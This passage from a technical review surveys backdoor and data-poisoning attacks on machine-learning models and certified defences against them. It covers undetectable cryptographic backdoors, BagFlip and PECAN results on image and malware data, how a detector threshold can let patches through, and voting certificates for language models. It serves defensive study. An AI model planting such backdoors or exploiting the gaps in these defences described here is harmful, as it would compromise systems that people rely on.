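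Results from cryptography concern a stronger attacker, who trains the model or edits it afterwards. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. For certain simple networks, the company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. It can then change almost any decision by slightly altering the loan application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its parameters.

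Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this a roadblock to certifying the robustness of a trained classifier. An efficient certifier couldn't tell vulnerable networks from honestly trained ones, so if it never approved a vulnerable network, it would have to reject nearly all the honestly trained ones too. But a sound certificate for a particular prediction still holds, whoever trained the network.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the undetectability proof to pretrained image classifiers with many layers, for an attacker who edits the parameters. They urge defenders to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Adding noise to the test input can neutralise a backdoor, but only for triggers up to a known size. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that some backdoors can be removed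 without detection if the true labels follow suitable mathematical patterns.

A defender may find it easier to judge a particular input than a whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker must change a classifier's label for a secret trigger input while changing its labels for at most a small share, ε, of all inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger is chosen at random, because defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose it freely.

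With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/V. V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The defender trains many predictors on small samples of the suspect classifier's answers and lets them vote on the input. If ε is small, most samples contain no altered answers. For V = 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million is easy to catch, but one that affects one in 1,000 may not be. With limited computing power, the defender can still win for any family that can be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all reasonably small computer programs.

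An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options, because the model has to learn the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of the training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can use the same training to learn to recognise it. The defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, labelled by whether they contain the trigger.

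Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than chance with this rule, so the defender could not recognise the triggers and the attacker could not use them.

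This result doesn't make backdoors easy to detect, because a defender who has never seen the trigger has no examples to learn from. It also doesn't cover the clean-label malware attack, which plants the trigger in the features of correctly labelled files. The cryptographic work doesn't settle that case either, because its attackers control more than the data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes provably undetectable triggers for data poisoning as an open problem, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic security.

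## How much measured protection remains as the limits widen

In theory, certification is possible only if the trigger is limited in some way, but the limit can be fairly wide. In experiments, certified protection shrinks long before the limit becomes as wide as theory allows. The BagFlip results show this most directly, because Zhang and colleagues tested the same defence against attackers who could change one feature, a few features, or all of them.

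### From one altered pixel to a whole new image

In the first set of tests, the attacker poisons the training data but adds no trigger. The defender trains 1,000 models, each on a bag of 100 images for MNIST or 300 files for EMBER. BagFlip switches each training feature with a probability of 10% or 20% on MNIST, and 5% or 10% on EMBER. Plain bagging adds no noise. The table gives certified accuracy. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters.

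| Dataset | Features altered per poisoned example | Poisoning rate | Plain bagging | BagFlip, less noise | BagFlip, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One | 0.5% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| MNIST | One | 1% | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| MNIST | One | 2% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |
| MNIST | All | 0.27% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 74.5% |
| MNIST | All | 0.53% | 61.5% | 56.7% | 39.2% |
| MNIST | All | 0.83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
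| EMBER | One | 0.13% | 66.0% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| EMBER | One | 0.20% | 0% | 57.4% | 41.2% |
| EMBER | All | 0.10% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| EMBER | All | 0.20% | 0% | 30.4% | 11.6% |
| EMBER | All | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plain bagging doesn't use a limit on features, so its certificates are the same whether or not the attacker can change the whole input. On MNIST they end at a poisoning rate of about 0.66%. At that rate, nearly half of all bags contain a poisoned image, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified. If the attacker can change only one pixel per image, BagFlip with 20% noise still certifies 24.2% of test images at three times that rate.

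This advantage disappears on MNIST when the attacker can rewrite whole images. The noise no longer hides the changes, but it still makes the models less accurate, so plain bagging does better at every poisoning rate where either method certifies anything.

EMBER is an exception. At a poisoning rate of 0.20%, BagFlip with 5% noise certifies 30.4% of files against complete rewriting, and plain bagging certifies none. At that rate, about 45% of the bags contain a rewritten file, so a certificate requires roughly 95% of the models to agree. Noise can't hide a complete rewrite, so it must have helped by making the models agree more often. Plain bagging also improved with slightly smaller bags of 280 files, certifying 14.7%.

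Zhang and colleagues also tested limits of two, four and eight features. On MNIST with 20% noise, certified accuracy fell with each increase. At eight pixels, the accuracy curve was almost the same as the one for complete rewriting, and plain bagging did better.

This is partly because the noisy versions of an original image and its altered copy overlap less as more pixels change. The overlap would be 100% if noise hid the change completely and 0% if it never did. At 20% noise, it is 40% for one altered pixel, 21% for four and 7% for eight. Eight pixels are about 1% of an MNIST digit, so at this noise level BagFlip improves on plain bagging only if attackers alter less than 1% of each image.

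### One-feature triggers

Even a one-feature trigger weakens the certificates considerably. On MNIST, BagFlip's certified accuracy at a given poisoning rate was much lower with the trigger than without it. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy with the trigger was zero, even when none of the training data was poisoned.

The CIFAR-10 result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. In their later tests, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the noise to 5% to keep BagFlip accurate on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. At that level, with four possible values per feature, a one-feature trigger can make some noisy samples 57 times as common as they would be without it, so a certificate requires 99.1% agreement. A unanimous vote by 1,000 models establishes only about 98.2%, which is too low at 5% noise and barely meets the 98.1% required at 10%.

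Each EMBER feature can take only two values in these tests, so the requirement at 5% noise is 97.4%. BagFlip could certify some files, but only when at most about 20 of the 600,000 training files were poisoned, a rate of a few thousandths of one percent.

BagFlip certified far more test images than RAB on easier tasks with a one-feature trigger. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip with 30% noise certified 95.8% of test images at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and 91.9% at 3%, while RAB certified none at either rate. On two CIFAR-10 classes, BagFlip certified 34.6% at a rate of 0.1%, and RAB certified none.

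RAB was unlikely to do well in this comparison, because its limit applies to the combined change across all poisoned images. At the highest noise level in the MNIST test, RAB certifies a radius of about 4.9 when all 1,000 models agree. That radius covers changing one pixel from black to white in each of 24 images, but 1.5% of this training set is about 190 images. Zhang and colleagues also treat a limit of one feature as equivalent to an l2 limit of 1. That l2 limit allows a one-pixel change, but it also allows a faint pattern over the whole image, so RAB has to cover many more attacks.

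PECAN improved on BagFlip in most of the one-feature tests. With 3,000 networks on MNIST, it certified more images at every poisoning rate when both defences used the same simple networks. When BagFlip used convolutional networks, which suit images better, PECAN led only up to a rate of 0.63%. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, only BagFlip certified any images. But PECAN defended against a stronger attacker, who could rewrite poisoned images completely. With 3,000 networks, its certificates can't cover more than 750 rewritten images, or 1.25% of the training set.

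Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against triggers that change every pixel slightly, which is case (c). With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was similar to that for one-feature triggers. PECAN therefore covers faint whole-image triggers. But 2/255 is only two levels in an ordinary image file, while the pattern blended in at 10% strength in the earlier example changes a typical value by about ten levels.

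Sosnin and colleagues tested Abstract Gradient Training on a classifier for retinal scans and also found weaker protection against the trigger than against changes to the training data. With no poisoned data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each value of the test image by 0.009. When the attacker changed only the training images, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of the original pretrained model only after about 500 images in a batch of 6,000 were changed by more than 0.02.

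### PECAN against image patches and malware triggers

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against actual attacks. For images, they poisoned 0.2% of a training set of 10,000 photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, with an 8-by-8-pixel patch as the trigger. For malware, they applied the attack of Severi and colleagues to 0.1% of the EMBER training files, with a three-feature trigger.

In the table, a certified defence abstains if the certified radius is too small for the poisoning rate, so attack success and accuracy cover only the predictions it accepts.

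| Test | Defence | Attack success | Correct, with trigger | Abstains, with trigger | Correct, no trigger | Abstains, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 95.5% | 4.5% | – | 89.7% | – |
| Images | Partition aggregation | 6.2% | 24.6% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| Images | Feature partition aggregation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Images | PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 77.3% | 69.6% | 24.0% |
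| Malware | None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Malware | Partition aggregation | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| Malware | Feature partition aggregation | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| Malware | PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |

PECAN's published figures for triggered images add up to 101%, so at least one of them contains a small error.

PECAN cuts attack success sharply in both tests, but it often abstains. If the antivirus company scanned 1,000 malware files with a trigger, PECAN would correctly flag about 295, let 22 through and give no verdict on the other 683. It would also give no verdict on 564 of every 1,000 files without a trigger.

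These abstention rates are high because the required majorities are large. The malware attack alters 600 files, which count as 1,200 insertions and deletions, so with 3,000 networks and two labels, PECAN can accept a label only if at least 2,700 networks vote for it with an evasion certificate. The image test used 100 networks and required about 90 certified votes. Partition aggregation needs the same majorities, but its votes don't need evasion certificates.

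Feature partition aggregation did best of the three certified defences on malware, except that it labelled fewer files correctly than partition aggregation. The attack always altered the same three features, so eight models were enough, each with about 290 features to learn from. For the image test, Zhang and colleagues divided each image's pixels among 256 models. Protecting against a 64-pixel patch takes at least 128 models, and with 256, each model received only four pixels. The models could do little more than guess, so the defence abstained on every image, which makes its 0% attack success rate meaningless.

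Feature partition aggregation's advantage over PECAN on malware also depended on the attacker using one fixed trigger. In another test, the attacker used three different triggers of three features each, so feature partition aggregation had to allow for nine altered features, which required 23 models. It labelled 13.1% of the triggered malware correctly and abstained on 86.7%. PECAN still had to allow for only three altered features, because it limits the changes to each test input separately. It labelled 36.7% correctly and abstained on 61.8%.

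### Defences that always answer

A company that needs a prediction for every file can have PECAN return the label with the most votes, even when that label isn't certified. Attack success on the triggered malware then rises from 2.2% to 25.5%, while accuracy rises to 74.5% with the trigger and 89.2% without it. Attack success was 67.2% without any defence, so the vote alone lowers it by about 42 percentage points, and refusing uncertified predictions lowers it by another 23.

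Zhang and colleagues compared this version with defences that offer no proof. The best of them on malware, Isolation Forest, had an attack success rate of 28.7%, with a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. PECAN was run only once, so the difference in attack success could easily be due to chance. Isolation Forest was more accurate than PECAN on files without a trigger, at 94.2%.

Isolation Forest removed 73,961 training files, including only 146 of the 600 poisoned ones. Another method, MDR, removed 647 files, none of them poisoned. Utomo and colleagues had much better results with Isolation Forest against conspicuous triggers at ten times the poisoning rate.

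On the image test, an uncertified defence called Friendly Noise, which adds noise to the training images, labelled 83.3% of triggered images correctly, and the attack succeeded on the other 16.7%. PECAN accepted and correctly labelled only 22.9%. Friendly Noise is far more useful in practice than PECAN against attacks it handles well, but nothing guarantees that it would work against a different attack.

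### The cost of each extra feature

In the malware experiments, Zhang and colleagues also varied the trigger limit from one feature to three. They trained a separate set of networks for each limit and tested each set against a trigger of that size.

| Features in the trigger | Attack success, no defence | PECAN correct, with trigger | PECAN abstains, with trigger | PECAN correct, no trigger | PECAN abstains, no trigger |
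|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 49.4% | 46.7% | 72.6% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 35.3% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |

When the attacker can change two more features, the attack becomes about four times as successful against an undefended classifier, and PECAN loses 30 percentage points of certified accuracy on untampered files. A company that widens the limit therefore accepts this loss across all the files it scans, even if nobody attacks it.

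The tests of PECAN stop at three features, but the triggers that Severi and colleagues put into working malware used 17. Three measurements aren't enough to predict PECAN's results at 17 features. For any protection to remain at that limit, further increases would have to reduce it much less per feature than the first two did.

### Mistakes that the poisoning didn't cause

Partition aggregation's certificates show that the backdoor did not get past the defence, despite an attack success rate of 33.9% on triggered malware.

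A prediction counted only if its certified radius was at least 1,200. The clean training set is exactly 1,200 insertions and deletions away from the poisoned one, so it lies within that radius. Each certificate therefore proves that an ensemble trained on the clean data would give the same triggered file the same wrong label. The attacker gained nothing on these files by poisoning the data.

The trigger may still have caused the mistakes by making clean models classify the malware as harmless, which would be evasion. The PECAN paper's formal definition of attack success includes only inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger, so under that definition evasion would explain all the mistakes.

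But the published figures don't match that definition. For partition aggregation, attack success, accuracy and abstention add up to 100%, so none of the total is left for malware that it mislabels both with and without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also report an "attack success rate" of 15.7% for partition aggregation on files without a trigger. Under the definition, that rate would have to be zero, because the model can't label the same file both correctly and wrongly. The 33.9% therefore appears to include ordinary mistakes as well as evasion.

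The tests with smaller triggers give a rough idea of how much of the rate comes from ordinary mistakes and how much from the trigger. Partition aggregation's rate was 25.2% with a one-feature trigger and 33.9% with two or three features, while its error rate on files without a trigger stayed between 14% and 16%. If the ensembles in these tests missed similar amounts of malware without the trigger, ordinary mistakes would account for at most about 25 percentage points of the 33.9%, and the three-feature trigger for at least about nine.

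The same reasoning applies even more strongly to PECAN, whose certificate compares the prediction with the one a clean ensemble would make on the original file, without the trigger. The attack stayed within both limits, so PECAN would have mislabelled every file in its 2.2% even without an attack. Under the formal definition, its attack success rate on this test is zero. Feature partition aggregation's 0.7% must also be ordinary mistakes, since its certificate covers the three altered features in training and at test time. The difference between 0.7% and 2.2% therefore comes from ordinary accuracy and how often each defence abstains, and doesn't show that one resists the attack better.

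### A setting that can switch off protection against triggers

This reasoning doesn't extend to PECAN's image results, because they depend on a setting called τ (tau). For the malware test, PECAN used CROWN-IBP to certify individual networks. For images it used PatchGuard++, a patch detector that works in three steps:

1. Classify the image with a network in which each internal value depends on only a small region of the picture. A patch can then corrupt only a limited group of these values.
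2. Move a mask across the internal values and classify the image again at each position. The mask is large enough to hide everything the patch has corrupted in at least one position.
3. Raise an alarm if any masked version gets a different label from the original with confidence above τ.

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) proves a guarantee for clean images whose masked versions all get the correct label with confidence above τ. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, at least one mask hides the patch completely, and that masked version still gets the correct label. The detector therefore either gives the correct label or raises an alarm.

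With a lower τ, more masked versions count, so both alarms and certificates become more common. On CIFAR-10, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the share of images with this guarantee from 68.9% to 76.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.8% to 78.0%. At τ = 1 the detector never raises an alarm, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so it can't guarantee anything about patches.

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.99 for the CIFAR-10 test and to 1 for a similar test on MNIST. They note that PECAN is equivalent to partition aggregation at τ = 1, so PECAN must have treated a network's vote as certified whenever the network raised no alarm. If it had required Xiang and Mittal's proof, no vote would have qualified at τ = 1, and PECAN would have abstained on every image.

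The MNIST results therefore come from voting alone. The attack used nine different 4-by-4-pixel patches, and both defences labelled 80.9% of the triggered images correctly, abstained on 18.6% and got 0.5% wrong. The certificates rule out an effect from the poisoned data but don't cover a patch that would fool clean models.

At τ = 0.99 the detector can raise alarms, but it can also miss an attack. For example, a patch might make one network label a picture "bird" instead of "plane". If the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label with only 95% confidence, that is below τ and raises no alarm. Unless another mask triggers one, PECAN counts the vote for "bird" as certified. The 0.9% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to the one patch tested, and a different patch of the same size might succeed more often.

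Zhang and colleagues chose the value of τ that gave the largest difference between accuracy and attack success. A company can't tune τ this way without already having examples of the attack. The patch also covered 6.25% of each picture, compared with 2.4% in Xiang and Mittal's CIFAR-10 tests.

### Larger models

The networks in PECAN's malware test were simple, and its CIFAR-10 patch test involved only two classes. Its attack tests used known attacks designed to change labels, not to make PECAN abstain. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests give little evidence of how PECAN would perform on large photographs, and the malware test altered lists of features without building working programs.

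Better models could improve the results, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* found that splitting the data doesn't always make full use of a single network's resistance to changed labels.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to language models. The method splits the training data among several models, which vote on each token of the answer. An ordinary certificate works poorly here because many different answers can be equally acceptable, so the method also calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful token.

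Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of an answer about cleaning products. "You" gets 45 votes, "To" gets 40, "First" gets 13 and "Mix" gets two. An attacker can make "To" win by changing three votes, which may be harmless. Making "Mix" win requires changing 28, because both leading words have to lose enough votes to fall behind it. The certificate that "Mix" won't win therefore holds against many more changed votes than the certificate that the winner won't change.

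Later tokens are harder to certify because each one depends on the tokens before it. In tests on models trained from human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker could certify that the first eight tokens would stay the same. For agents that call other software, they certified that an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the training dataset couldn't cause a chosen harmful call. In separate tests with practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

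The example limit in this work allows arbitrary changes to training examples, so it covers documents written from scratch, as in case (a). The certificates don't treat a trigger in the prompt as a separate part of the attack, so they don't cover a prompt that would also mislead cleanly trained models. Running all the models for every token is also slow. Retraining only part of each model reduces the delay, but Ghitu and Wicker found that it weakens the guarantees.
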